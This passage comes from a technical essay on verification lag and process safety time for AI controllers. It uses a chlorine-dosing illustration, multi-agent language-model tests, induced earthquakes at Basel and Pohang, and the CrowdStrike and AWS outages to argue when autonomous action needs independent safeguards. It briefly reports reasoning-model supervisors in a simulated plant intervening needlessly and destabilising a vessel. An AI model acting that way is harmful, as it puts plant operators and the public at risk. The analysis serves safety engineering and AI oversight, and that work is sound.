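apart from a constant that represents the faulty agents. The multiplier $a$ is the only difference from the chlorine equation. It falls below 1 when the agents that hold the truth draw the others towards it. As $a$ approaches 1, the limit on $b$ becomes the one in the table, which is 0.618 for a delay of two rounds. At $a = 0.5$ the limit for that delay is 0.78, so prompt contact with well-informed colleagues leaves room for stronger verification. If messages between the agents are equally late, the benefit disappears. The pull of the neighbours then adds to the verifier's gain, and the sum has to stay below 0.618.

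Itkin first tested the prediction on a simulated ten-node network without language models. In this network, the verifier's correction levelled off for large errors. For delays of one, two and three rounds, sustained swings began at 1.017 times the predicted limit, the first strength tested above it. This confirms that the linear calculation can locate where instability begins in a mildly nonlinear system whose equation is known.

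The first relevant test with language models used eight numerical questions and groups of three agents that answered freely. Code outside the models calculated a suggested answer by subtracting half of an error from the agent's current estimate, and the prompt told the agents to follow the suggestion. The error was either the current one or the one from five rounds earlier. Subtracting half the error is a gain of 0.5, which is well below the stability limit of 2 with no delay but well above the limit of 0.285 with a five-round delay.

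Five of the six models gave clearly more variable answers with the longer delay. For Qwen3.6-35B, the standard deviation of the scaled error rose from 0.055 to 0.265. In those five models, 96% to 100% of runs overshot the true value in both directions under the longer delay, compared with at most 4% without it. The sixth, Mistral-Nemo-12B, did so in 58% of runs, but its increase in variability was not statistically significant.

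This result is exploratory and weaker evidence about verification than it may look. The code imposed the correction rule, so the experiment shows that language models will pass on a badly timed correction when told to, but not that they would correct themselves by such a rule. Itkin also found that the software had mislabelled the delays by one round, and that the planned comparison, which kept only runs with enough movement, could not be made for two of the models.

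A larger study in September 2026 removed the imposed rule. It used 400 factual questions, half from PsiloQA and half from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Three agents running one Qwen model answered each question over 48 successive states, alongside four fixed peers that always gave wrong answers. Another copy of the same model checked the answers against a short piece of evidence, either at once or five rounds late. Itkin tested whether the share of wrong answers fluctuated more when the check was late.

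Itkin couldn't determine even the direction of the effect, because agents often declined to answer and an abstention is neither right nor wrong. Depending on how the missing answers are scored, the change in fluctuation could be anywhere from −0.142 to +0.134 for TruthfulQA and from −0.211 to +0.213 for PsiloQA. Abstentions made up 94% of the missing scores. Only 18 of the 400 questions had complete scores under both delays, and using those alone would have selected questions by how the model behaved. A later analysis found that agents abstained 1.2 percentage points less often on TruthfulQA when checks were late, but this doesn't show that they gave more correct answers.

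### What a linear model cannot show about real agents

In a linear model, doubling the error always doubles the response, so above the stability limit, errors grow without end. No real process allows this. In the chlorine table, a gain of 0.6 produces a dose 3.09 milligrams per litre too low at 15:20. If the right dose is 2, the pump would have to remove chlorine from the water. If the same calculation keeps the dose from falling below zero, the dose instead swings about every two hours between no chlorine and a little over 5 milligrams per litre. The linear limit correctly predicts that small errors will grow, but it cannot predict how large the swings will become or how much damage will remain after an operator restores stability.

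Some quantities, such as the share of wrong answers in a debate, cannot overshoot below zero. Itkin shows that in a simple model with this restriction, the error falls to zero under late correction and stays there, provided that nothing creates new errors. With a steady source of new errors, the error can still oscillate. In one example with a delay of one round, it repeats the cycle 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1.

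The largest difference between the model and a real agent is in the correction gain. An engineer sets the gain of a PID controller, but a language-model agent has no preset gain. It may ignore a small error, respond drastically to a large one, and change its response when an operator rewords the prompt. It may also predict the effects of actions that have not yet shown up in the sensor readings, which is a standard remedy for delay, and the equation then no longer describes it. To apply the limit to such an agent, an operator would first have to measure how far it moves the setpoint for errors of different sizes, and repeat the measurement whenever the language model or its instructions changed.

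## Why physical errors are harder to undo than software errors

A dose 0.3 too low cancels an earlier dose 0.3 too high in the stability calculations, but not in a real water main, because different customers drink the two lots of water. The harm that remains after a late correction depends on how far anyone can reverse the original action, and several different obstacles can make an action irreversible.

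### Four meanings of "irreversible"

Some equipment can push a process in only one direction. The dosing pump in the waterworks illustration can add chlorine but can't remove it, so when the level is too high, the AI's strongest correction is to stop dosing. Likewise, nobody can remove insulin once a pump has delivered it.

Other actions can be reversed, but only slowly. Skogestad's cooking plate gains about 450 degrees in three minutes at full power. With the power off, it takes nearly seven minutes to lose nine-tenths of that, because it can cool only by giving off heat to the room.

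Damage can also remain after the measured quantity has returned to its setpoint. If the AI doses too little chlorine and a customer falls ill, restoring the dose will return the analyser's readings to normal but won't cure the customer.

Finally, the effects of an action can continue, or even grow, after the action stops. Overdosed water already in the main keeps flowing towards customers after the pump has returned to the correct dose.

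Equipment that counteracts the error would help in some of these cases. A second pump could add a chemical that neutralises chlorine, and a fan could cool the plate faster, but neither would help the sick customer.

### What a 43-minute lag leaves in the pipes

In the version of the illustration with a stirred tank at the end of the main, an overdose of 0.5 milligrams per litre takes 43.4 minutes to detect. At 120 cubic metres an hour, the pump misdoses about 87 cubic metres of water in that time. Sixty of those are still in the main, and the other 27 have entered the tank, where mixing has spread their surplus chlorine through all 120 cubic metres of the tank's water. To remove all the surplus, staff would have to dump the contents of both the main and the tank. That is 180 cubic metres, about twice what the pump misdosed.

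Even if the AI restores the correct dose the moment it detects the error, the surplus leaving the tank rises for another 30 minutes while the water in the main arrives. In the symbols used earlier, where $h$ is the detection threshold, $A$ the error's eventual effect, $D$ the dead time and $T$ the time constant, the surplus peaks at

$$y_{\text{peak}} = h\,e^{-D/T} + A\left(1 - e^{-D/T}\right)$$

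With a threshold of 0.1, an error of 0.5 and a dead time half the time constant, the surplus peaks at 0.26 milligrams per litre. If the error began at noon, the surplus would peak at about 1:13 and stay above 0.1 until about 2:10. To keep the peak under 0.25, the AI would have to correct the dose when the reading reached 0.088, which is too small for the analyser to distinguish from noise.

### Earthquakes after the pumps stop

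The effects of an action underground can outlast it by years. Engineers building an enhanced geothermal system pump high-pressure water into hot, nearly watertight rock. The pressure opens cracks, through which they later circulate water to bring up heat. Opening the cracks causes earthquakes, nearly all too small to feel.

Friction holds a crack in place. It slips when

$$\tau > \mu(\sigma - p)$$

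where $\tau$ is the stress along the crack, $\sigma$ is the stress pressing its sides together, $p$ is the water pressure inside it and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. Pumping raises $p$. When the pump stops, the pressure near the well begins to fall, but water continues to spread outwards, so $p$ can still be rising in cracks further away. *Reconsidering the Causes of the Post-Injection Induced Seismicity*, a conference poster, describes this spreading pressure as the commonest trigger. It also notes that, in most of the cases where large earthquakes shut down such projects, the earthquakes came after injection had ended.

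In one such project, under the Swiss city of Basel, the operator injected about 11,500 cubic metres of water into a well 5 kilometres deep. The timeline below combines *Statistical analysis of the induced Basel 2006 earthquake sequence* (Bachmann, Wiemer and colleagues, 2011) with the operator's presentation, *Geological and hydraulic evaluation of the Basel 1 geothermal reservoir* (Ladner, Schanz and Häring, 2007). The later entries come from *Basel Induced Seismicity* (Kraft, Herrmann and colleagues, 2018).

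| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2006 | Injection begins |
| 8 December, about 4:00 | The operator reduces the pressure after a magnitude 2.6 earthquake |
| 8 December, about 11:33 | The operator stops injection |
| 8 December, 16:48 | A magnitude 3.4 earthquake shakes the city |
| 8 December, one to two hours later | The operator opens the well to release pressure |
| January and February 2007 | Three more earthquakes exceed magnitude 3 |
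| April 2011 | The well is closed, and its pressure slowly begins to rise |
| February and March 2017 | Earthquakes become markedly more frequent, reaching magnitude 1.8 |
| July to October 2017 | The well is reopened in weekly steps |

The magnitude 3.4 earthquake came five hours after the pumps stopped. It caused fine cracks in plaster and led to damage claims of about $7 million. The authorities ended the project after a risk study.

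The operator had been following a "traffic light", a rule that ties each response to the size of the earthquakes so far, the ground motion and the public's reaction. According to Ladner and colleagues, the operator could not increase the flow after an earthquake of magnitude 2.3. An intermediate stage allowed the operator to pump slowly, stop, or release some of the pressure. The rule required the operator to stop pumping and release as much pressure as possible only after an earthquake above magnitude 2.9. The first earthquake above that threshold was the magnitude 3.4, so the strictest response became compulsory only after the damage. Bachmann and colleagues found that the operator's actions were consistent with the rule but concluded that the rule had not been sufficient. *Validating induced seismicity forecast models* (2016) states that the early earthquakes had suggested that people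 would soon feel one, and that the traffic light failed to anticipate it.

Bachmann and colleagues fitted the earthquakes after the stop with a formula seismologists use for aftershocks, in which the rate after $t$ days is proportional to $1/(t+c)^p$, and found $c = 0.38$ days and $p = 1.33$. If the formula holds throughout, half of these earthquakes come within three days of the stop, but almost a quarter come after the first month. They estimated that the rock would take 31 years to return to its normal level of activity, with a range of 17 to 60.

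The mix of earthquake sizes changed too. With each one-unit increase in magnitude, earthquakes were about 36 times rarer during injection but only about 14 times rarer afterwards. An operator who extrapolated from the mix recorded during injection would therefore have underestimated the share of large earthquakes to come.

Closing the well in 2011 was another action with a long verification lag. The well had stood mostly open since 2007, and a third of the injected water had flowed back out. Almost six years after it was shut, earthquakes increased markedly, which the Swiss Seismological Service judged was probably due to the rising pressure. Reopening the well could relieve that pressure, but nothing could restore the original rock. Ladner and colleagues reported that the injection had made the fractures 400 times better at carrying water and that the change was irreversible, as the project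 intended.

The delay at Pohang, in South Korea, was longer and the result much worse. On 15 November 2017, about two months after the last of five high-pressure injections at a geothermal site, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake injured dozens of people and forced more than 1,700 into emergency housing. In Stanford News' *Lessons from Pohang*, the geophysicist William Ellsworth says there is "no doubt" that the project caused the earthquake. If the operators had checked only for a large earthquake within a month of the last injection, they would have judged it safe.

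Basel and Pohang are notorious partly because they are unusual. In most injection projects, the majority of earthquakes occur while the pumps are running. But a stopping rule also has to work in the exceptional cases, so its threshold must be far enough below the magnitude people want to avoid to allow for any growth that may follow after injection stops. The chlorine dose needed the same kind of margin, which could be calculated, but nobody knows in advance how large the margin must be for an untested body of rock.

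An alternative is to forecast the later earthquakes and count them before deciding whether to continue. *Autonomous decision-making against induced seismicity in deep fluid injections* (2018) proposes a traffic light of this kind. Its model assumes that the rate of earthquakes is proportional to the rate of injection while the pump runs, and then decays as $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is now a time constant. Since

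$$\int_0^\infty e^{-t/\tau}\,dt = \tau$$

the expected number of earthquakes still to come when the pump stops is the number that a further time $\tau$ of pumping at the same rate would have caused. An operator who stops at the acceptable limit has therefore already exceeded it.

How many earthquakes come late depends heavily on the shape of the decay. Bachmann and colleagues' formula leaves almost one in four for after the first month, while an exponential decay that produced half its earthquakes just as quickly would leave about one in 2,000. They also compared eight statistical models against the Basel record, and one that accounted for the injection rate performed best, though they ran this test years after the event.

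A live forecast also needs good readings when earthquakes are most frequent. Herrmann, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *A Consistent High-Resolution Catalog of Induced Seismicity in Basel*, searched 12 years of recordings and found more than 280,000 earthquakes, including 50 in a single minute when injection was at its highest. During injection, the usual ratio of small to large earthquakes broke down. They couldn't tell whether the rock had behaved differently or overlapping signals had hidden the smaller earthquakes. They warn that, in either case, the breakdown may limit what real-time rules can achieve.

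### Rollback and its limits in software

Software engineers can roll back a failed change by restoring an exact copy of the previous version. They can also stage a release by installing the change on a few machines, watching the results, and extending it to more machines only if nothing goes wrong. A waterworks can't restore its water to an earlier state from a saved copy, and if the town has a single main, it can't try a new dose on 1% of the supply first.

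Both remedies can fail. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a file of new threat-detection rules that made them crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new rules used 21 inputs, but the program on each computer supplied only 20, so it tried to read past the end of its data. Several earlier files of the same type had worked because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. Their success therefore did not show that a file using that input would work.

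CrowdStrike released the program itself in stages, but it sent out these files by a different route that had no stages. The company withdrew the file within an hour and a half. By then, many computers were crashing each time they started and couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Bringing about 99% of the Windows installations back online took ten days. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* lists an IT system used by more than half of the UK's general medical practices among those affected. Patients missed appointments, and repairing the system did not undo that.

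CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages as well. It tries them on a few machines, then releases them more widely, pausing after each wider release for "bake-in time" to gather telemetry. This pause is a hold time, a compulsory wait between actions.

The second failure began on 19 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet. Conventional automation, rather than AI, acted on old information. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes several copies of a program that updated the internet addresses of a database called DynamoDB. Before applying a plan, each copy checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force. One copy ran unusually slowly, and while it was working, another copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy's check was now out of date, and it overwrote the newer plan with its old one. A clean-up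 routine then deleted the old plan as obsolete, which removed every address for the database in the affected region. The automation could not repair the resulting state, so engineers had to.

Engineers restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted almost 12 hours longer. Other AWS systems relied on the database to track physical servers through short-term registrations called leases. Many leases expired during the outage, and when the database returned, the management system tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually cleared the queue by limiting new work and restarting machines. That left a backlog of network settings, so new servers started without working connections. Automatic health checks then repeatedly removed healthy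 equipment from service and put it back, until engineers switched off the automatic removal.

AWS therefore had the same problem as the operator at Basel, because the effects continued after the original fault was gone. The difference between physical and software errors is one of degree. An error is easy to undo when someone can restore the earlier state exactly and quickly, and when little has happened in response to the error in the meantime. Software is usually easy to restore because it is easy to copy. But once other machines or people have acted on the faulty result, a software error is no easier to undo than an error in a chemical plant. An office heated two degrees too much overnight is easier to put right than a deleted file without a backup. Still, errors in most industrial processes are hard to undo, because the processes change material that nobody can copy and there is often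 only one plant to experiment on.

### When a small trial is worth the wait

An action that is hard to undo may be worth delaying even when its average result looks good. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument precise in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of developing a natural area. A developer who waits can still build next year, but can't restore the wilderness after building if it proves more valuable than expected. If better information is on the way, waiting has an extra value, called option value, because it keeps both choices open. Option value exists even for a decision-maker who cares only about the average result and doesn't mind risk.

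An action that gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 with probability 0.1 has an expected value of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$, so doing nothing is better. If a delay that loses 2 would reveal the outcome in advance, the decision-maker could act only in the good case, and the expected value would be $0.9 \times 10 - 2 = 7$.

Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes that the decision-maker learns more while waiting, but in process control that often doesn't happen. The waterworks can wait all week without learning how its water would respond to a dose it has never used. When evidence about an action comes only from taking it, waiting alone incurs a loss of 2 without providing any of that evidence.

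A small trial can recover much of the value. Suppose the AI takes one-tenth of the action, waits for the result at the same cost of 2, and takes the rest only if the trial succeeds. In the good case it still gains 10 in total. In the bad case it loses 10 instead of 100. The plan is worth

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 - 2 = 6$$

Caution does not always win, however. If the possible loss is only 5, the waiting costs more than the protection is worth.

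| Plan | Possible loss of 100 | Possible loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act fully at once | −1 | 8.5 |
| Try one-tenth, then decide | 6 | 6.95 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

With these probabilities, the trial is better than immediate action once the possible loss exceeds about 22. If the possible loss is above 700, even a one-tenth trial is too dangerous, and doing nothing is best.

The calculation assumes that a bad trial can be detected. In the waterworks, an error of 1 milligram per litre takes 36 minutes to detect. A trial one-fifth the size produces an error of 0.2, which takes 72 minutes, and a trial one-tenth the size produces an error of 0.1, which never rises above the detection threshold. Smaller trials limit the damage but take longer to reveal an error, and below a certain size they never reveal it.

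It also assumes that the trial predicts the full action. That is reasonable for chlorine, where twice the dose has roughly twice the effect, but much less reasonable for a geological fault that holds until the pressure reaches some unknown level and then slips. Let $q$ be the chance that a harmful action passes its trial and then causes the full loss of 100. The trial plan is then worth $6 - 9q$, which falls to zero when $q$ is two-thirds. The early CrowdStrike files were misleading trials of this kind because they never used the broken part.

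Doing nothing can also be unsafe. If contamination enters the source water, holding the old dose while a trial runs may let microbes reach customers. Like an overdose, this can't be undone. A trial makes sense only if its result will arrive within the process safety time, the interval between a failure and the harm it causes if no protection acts.

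## When the lag makes autonomous action unsafe

Process safety time comes from functional safety, the engineering of equipment meant to prevent accidents when something else fails. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define it. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process industries such as oil refining and chemicals. By the same reasoning, if an AI controller's wrong action can do serious harm before anyone has recognised the error and stopped its effects, feedback is not a safeguard against that error, however accurate the sensors are.

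### Process safety time

IEC 61511 defines process safety time as the period from a failure in the process or its control system to the harmful event, if the safety system does nothing. A note to the definition calls this a property of the process only, so a faster valve does not change it. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a slightly different definition from IEC 61508, in which the period ends at the deadline for completing preventive action. When the failure is a wrong command from an AI, process safety time and verification lag both start with the command.

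Ed Marszal, a member of the IEC 61511 committee, explains in a podcast from the safety consultancy Kenexis why engineers often misuse the term "process safety time". If the pump that cools a chemical reactor fails, coolant keeps moving for a while before heat builds up and the temperature leaves its normal range. Minutes may pass before the temperature reaches the setting at which the safety system trips, and the metal sleeve around the temperature probe also has to warm up. Process safety time includes these delays, even though the safety system can't use them to respond. The committee plans to base its requirement on the time from the trip to the explosion and call it "maximum equipment response time". In February, IEC (2026) was still selling the 2016 edition, which has the old wording.

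Carmakers follow similar reasoning under the standard ISO 26262. Its counterpart to process safety time is the fault-tolerant time interval, the minimum time from a fault in a car's electronics to a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the time to detect the fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than this interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) points out that, when applying this rule, engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

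### The time budget

For a slow process under feedback control, the test is

$$t_{\text{lag}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{remedy}} + m < t_{\text{safety}}$$

where $t_{\text{lag}}$ is the verification lag, $t_{\text{decide}}$ is the time to choose a remedy, $t_{\text{remedy}}$ is the time the remedy takes to work, $m$ is a margin and $t_{\text{safety}}$ is the process safety time.

Suppose the stirred tank in the waterworks illustration feeds a 40-cubic-metre pipe that leads to the first customer. At 120 cubic metres an hour, water takes 30 minutes to travel through the main and 20 minutes through this pipe. Some of it passes through the tank almost at once, so the first misdosed water reaches a customer after 50 minutes. The managers want no misdosed water to reach any customer, so the process safety time is 50 minutes.

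At noon the AI sets the dose 0.5 milligrams per litre too high. The analyser at the tank's outlet needs 43 minutes to reveal this. An alarm then prompts the AI to act outside its normal schedule. It takes 5 minutes to rule out a faulty analyser and decide to stop the supply, and a valve just before the first customer takes another 5 minutes to close:

$$43 + 5 + 5 = 53 > 50$$

The valve closes 3 minutes late, after 6 cubic metres of water have passed, so feedback fails as a safeguard even if no safety margin is required. Correcting the dose instead would not help, because the misdosed water would still be on its way. In Marszal's terms, the response needs 10 minutes, but only 7 of the 50 are available. An engineer who compared the 10-minute response with the full 50 minutes would wrongly conclude that there was a fivefold margin.

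Whether the valve closes in time depends on the size of the overdose. An overdose of 1 milligram per litre takes 36 minutes to detect, which leaves 4 minutes to spare. An overdose of 0.2 milligrams per litre takes 72 minutes, so the valve closes 32 minutes late.

Whether the lag makes autonomous action unsafe also depends on how harm is defined. The first misdosed water contains hardly any surplus chlorine. If the managers could show that a surplus below 0.1 milligrams per litre is harmless, harm would begin at 63 minutes instead of 50, and the valve would close 10 minutes before that. This 10-minute margin would apply to an error of any size, because water that reaches the detection threshold at the analyser is still 20 minutes from the first customer.

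In *Process Safety Time*, the industry association EEMUA adds a note to its definition that the safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. The next table repeats the calculation for the 0.5 overdose at different flows, under the strict definition of harm.

| Flow (m³/h) | Verification lag | Lag plus 10 minutes | Process safety time | Valve closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
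| 72 | 72 min | 82 min | 83 min | 1 min early |
| 120 | 43 min | 53 min | 50 min | 3 min late |
| 180 | 29 min | 39 min | 33 min | 6 min late |

When water flows faster, the lag and the time to harm both shrink, but the valve takes just as long to close. The time budget is therefore tightest at peak demand, whereas the stability limit on the correction gain is tightest at night. Testing the AI only at night would cover the worst case for overshoot, but it would test feedback as a safeguard only under the most favorable conditions.

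A common rule of thumb allows a safety system only half of the available time and leaves the rest as margin. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls this rule somewhat arbitrary and uses the margin specifically to allow for equipment that slows down as valves stick and sensors foul. Halving the time allows for a slowdown of about 7% a year, compounded over ten years. For valves in clean conditions, Dearden suggests 2% a year, which would lengthen the 5-minute closing time to about 6 minutes after ten years. That increase is small compared with the effect of a smaller error or a higher flow, so most of the margin in a slow process has to cover uncertainty in the lag itself. For example, if fouling doubled the analyser's detection threshold, the 1-milligram overdose would take 43 minutes to detect instead of 36, and it would also fail the test.

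### The argument and its four premises

The case against leaving an AI to act alone in such a process has four premises.

1. The AI's action may be wrong.
2. Evidence of the error arrives only after the verification lag.
3. Serious harm may come before anyone can act on that evidence.
4. No other safeguard covers the gap.

If all four are true, autonomous action is unsafe in that process. "Unsafe" here means that no safeguard would stop a credible error from causing serious harm, not that harm is likely on any particular day. The AI might run the waterworks for years without an accident.

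The time budget shows whether harm can occur before a remedy. Other safeguards may exist elsewhere in the plant, and the time budget alone cannot rule them out.

### Prediction, small steps and independent protection

An AI with a good enough model of the process might predict the result of an action before taking it, and so not need to wait for evidence. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested this idea under unusually favourable conditions. Reasoning models (language models that work through intermediate steps before answering) supervised a simulated chemical plant that is unstable without control. They could change setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops or start approved procedures, but not move valves directly. Before acting, a model could query a simulator that started from the plant's exact state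 and included the current disturbance. A separate check then ran the same simulator six hours ahead and rejected actions that would cause a shutdown or make one happen sooner.

The models stabilised the plant in almost every disturbance that shut it down under basic control. But they still made errors even with perfect prediction. They intervened in disturbances that would have corrected themselves and abandoned their earlier diagnoses. They also destabilised the amount of liquid in one vessel over several steps, which a check on single actions could miss.

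A real simulator would have errors, and Alhazmi notes that the models and the check depended on the same simulator, so the check could miss a mistake that came from it. In the waterworks, a simulator without data on organic matter in the source water could approve a wrong dose even if it calculated the movement of chlorine perfectly. Prediction makes wrong actions rarer but does not detect those that remain. To rely on prediction alone, the waterworks would have to show that wrong actions are rare enough to tolerate with no later safeguard.

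Another reply is to accept that some actions will be wrong but keep them too small to do serious harm. Limiting the size of each step is not enough. Suppose the waterworks allows changes of no more than 0.1 milligrams per litre, and the AI wrongly estimates that the water needs more chlorine. Starting at noon, it raises the dose by 0.1 every 10 minutes. The error first shows on the analyser at 1:03, after seven steps have raised the dose by 0.7. The plant in *Narrow and Deep* avoids this problem by also limiting the cumulative change. Even a cumulative limit does not help where the harm depends little on the size of the action, as with a geological fault that slips at an unknown pressure. A limit tight enough to make every error harmless may also leave the AI unable to respond to real contamination.

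Independent protection is a more direct answer to the argument, which fails if another safeguard acts in time. Safety engineers commonly give this job to a separate system with its own sensors, logic and valves. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), a national edition of IEC guidance that the IEC has since replaced, shows how protection can be less independent than it looks. In one example, a controller and a safety trip share a level sensor, which fails and gives a low reading. The controller opens a valve to raise the level, and the trip cannot detect that the level is now too high. In another, a level sensor backs up a pressure sensor, but the vessel may exceed its pressure limit before the level looks abnormal.

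A trip wired to the waterworks' existing analyser would share the AI's sensor and react too late. A limit on the dosing pump would act at once because it checks the command instead of the result. It could block a dose that would be dangerous in any water, but not one that is only 0.5 too high for today's water.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes the same limitation in a coating machine run by a language-model agent. An interlock, a device that blocks unsafe operations, stops any command from the agent that it would stop from the operator's panel. But the safety layer has no model of the coating process, so the researchers assess each coating separately by measuring how well it reflects X-rays. They can discard a bad mirror, whereas the waterworks' water is already flowing towards customers.

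### When doing nothing is also dangerous

Stopping the AI from acting is not always safe. In five of Alhazmi's 13 test scenarios, basic control always ended in a shutdown unless the supervisor intervened, while in another five the right decision was to do nothing. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) deals with a similar problem in vehicles that cannot immediately reach a safe state by switching the driving system off. A backup has to take over within the fault-tolerant time interval.

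This objection is correct, but it does not make the autonomous action safe. Acting and waiting can both be unsafe, and someone then has to compare them. The time budget helps because it applies to waiting too. Suppose the AI suspects that contaminated water has just passed the pump. If a test takes 30 minutes and the valve takes 5, the AI can wait for the result and still close the valve 15 minutes before the water reaches anyone. If the only test is a bacterial culture that takes a day, the waterworks has to act on suspicion or accept the risk.

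Closing the valve may cut off customers' supply, but engineers can work out the consequences in advance. Alhazmi's models likewise had four prepared procedures, including cutting production in stages and holding the plant at its lowest stable rate. An AI under time pressure is less likely to be wrong when it chooses a response that engineers have already checked than when it invents one.

### People face the same lag

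None of the four premises requires the controller to be an AI. If the argument is sound, it seems to imply that human operators are unsafe too, yet they run slow plants every day, mostly without disaster.

The problem also applies to human operators, and safety engineering already limits how much a plant can rely on them. *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the chance that an operator fails to take a required safety action at typically 1 in 10, and 1 in 100 at best. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm that needs a human response as a low-integrity safeguard if it reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. If a plant's owner claims a larger reduction, the alarm and the operator's response have to meet the requirements for a full safety system. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, HSE advised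 in 1997 that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator responding to a control-system alarm.

Operators also have to pass a time test. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time from an alarm to the harmful event as

$$t = \frac{y_{\text{harm}} - y_{\text{alarm}}}{r}$$

where $y_{\text{alarm}}$ and $y_{\text{harm}}$ are the values of the measured quantity at the alarm and at the harmful event, and $r$ is its rate of change. They compare the result with an EEMUA guideline that an operator needs at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act.

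The researchers applied the method to a plant that makes para-xylene, a petrochemical. In one scenario, a compressor's outlet temperature sets off an alarm at 80 degrees Celsius, and the equipment's limit is 120. The operator would have 20 minutes to respond only if the temperature rose by no more than 2 degrees a minute. The researchers simulated this fault and two others, a rise in column pressure and a fall in liquid level, and all three left the operator far less than the recommended time. They concluded that an operator's response to these alarms could not count as independent protection.

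A well-designed plant has safeguards for when its operators don't correct a mistake in time. These safeguards also help when an AI takes over the operator's job, so the lag alone does not make the AI unsafe there.

The number of actions may change, however. An operator who adjusts the chlorine once in an eight-hour shift takes one action, while an AI that acts every 10 minutes takes 48. If each action is equally likely to be wrong, the AI makes 48 times as many errors, and a safeguard that fails once in 100 uses will let 48 times as many through. To keep the risk the same, the AI's error rate per action would have to be one forty-eighth of the operator's. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier (2025) make the related point that a faster loop leaves less time for verification when attackers can feed an AI agent false information.

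### What a human supervisor can add

Having a person supervise the AI does not shorten the lag if both receive the same telemetry. Until 12:43, the readings after an overdose of 0.5 do not differ reliably from those after a correct dose, so experience would not help an operator tell them apart. A better statistical method might find the error slightly earlier, but the waterworks could run it in software.

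The supervisor may even slow the response. If the operator takes 20 minutes to respond (the bottom of the EEMUA range) and the valve takes 5, the total is 43 + 20 + 5 = 68 minutes. The valve then closes 18 minutes late instead of 3.

A person is more useful before the action, when they may know something the telemetry does not show. An operator may have heard that a contractor will flush the main that afternoon, or that the latest delivery of chlorine is stronger than usual. CISA and its partner agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, including additional sensors and their own senses. For example, a waterworks employee could test a sample by hand near the pump. Someone who approves each dose based on the same data the AI uses adds much less.

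This safeguard can weaken with time. CISA's guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because they are unreliable and can invent information. A shorter lag would not remove that concern.

### Which premise each design attacks

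Autonomous action becomes safe if engineers make any one of the four premises false. The table shows the main options applied to the 0.5 overdose at a flow of 120 cubic metres an hour.

| Design response | Premise it attacks | Effect in the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Better prediction, or a person's check before the action | The action may be wrong | Fewer wrong doses, but no earlier detection of those that remain |
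| Faster or better-placed sensors | Evidence arrives only after the lag | An analyser near the pump detects the overdose in about 6 minutes, so the valve closes after 16 |
| Limits on step size and cumulative change, and hold times | Serious harm may come first | Less surplus chlorine in the water when the evidence arrives |
| More storage before the first customer | Serious harm may come first | Another 20 cubic metres of pipe raises the process safety time to 60 minutes, so the valve closes 7 minutes early |
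| An independent safety layer, or a fallback that takes over in time | No other safeguard covers the gap | A separate sensor and valve stop the water even if the AI does nothing |

A hold time stops the AI from adding further errors before evidence of the first one arrives, but it does nothing about the first error.

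## Missing and misleading readings, and ways to get evidence sooner

The time budget is valid only if the instruments eventually reveal an error, and sometimes they never do. Evidence is late when a correct reading is still on its way, and the controller can wait for it if the delay is known. Evidence is absent when no reading that could reveal the error will arrive, perhaps because the sensor has failed or the error is too small for it to detect. False confirmation is a reading that indicates success when the action has failed. It does more harm than a missing reading because it gives the controller a reason to stop checking.

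### Confirmation that carries no information

False confirmation often comes from mistaking a read-back for a measurement of the result. Suppose the AI in the waterworks illustration asks for a dose of 1 milligram per litre, and the pump's controller reports that it is delivering that dose. The controller calculates the figure from the pump's speed and the strength printed on the chlorine tank. If the solution has lost half its strength in storage, the water receives only 0.5 milligrams per litre, but the report will stay at 1 for as long as the pump runs. An AI that relied on the report alone would have an unlimited verification lag.

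Bayes' rule shows why more readings of this kind don't help. If $W$ means that the result is wrong, $R$ that it is right, and $z$ is the reading, then

$$\frac{P(W \mid z)}{P(R \mid z)} = \frac{P(z \mid W)}{P(z \mid R)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(R)}$$

A reading that depends only on the command is as likely when the result is wrong as when it is correct. The first fraction on the right-hand side is then 1, so the odds of an error stay the same however many of these readings are taken.

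The danger comes from treating such a reading as informative. Suppose one valve in 100 sticks when commanded to close, and an operator believes a light shows the valve's position with 99% accuracy. When the light goes out, the operator will put the chance of a stuck valve at about 1 in 9,800. If the light shows only the command, the chance is still 1 in 100.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

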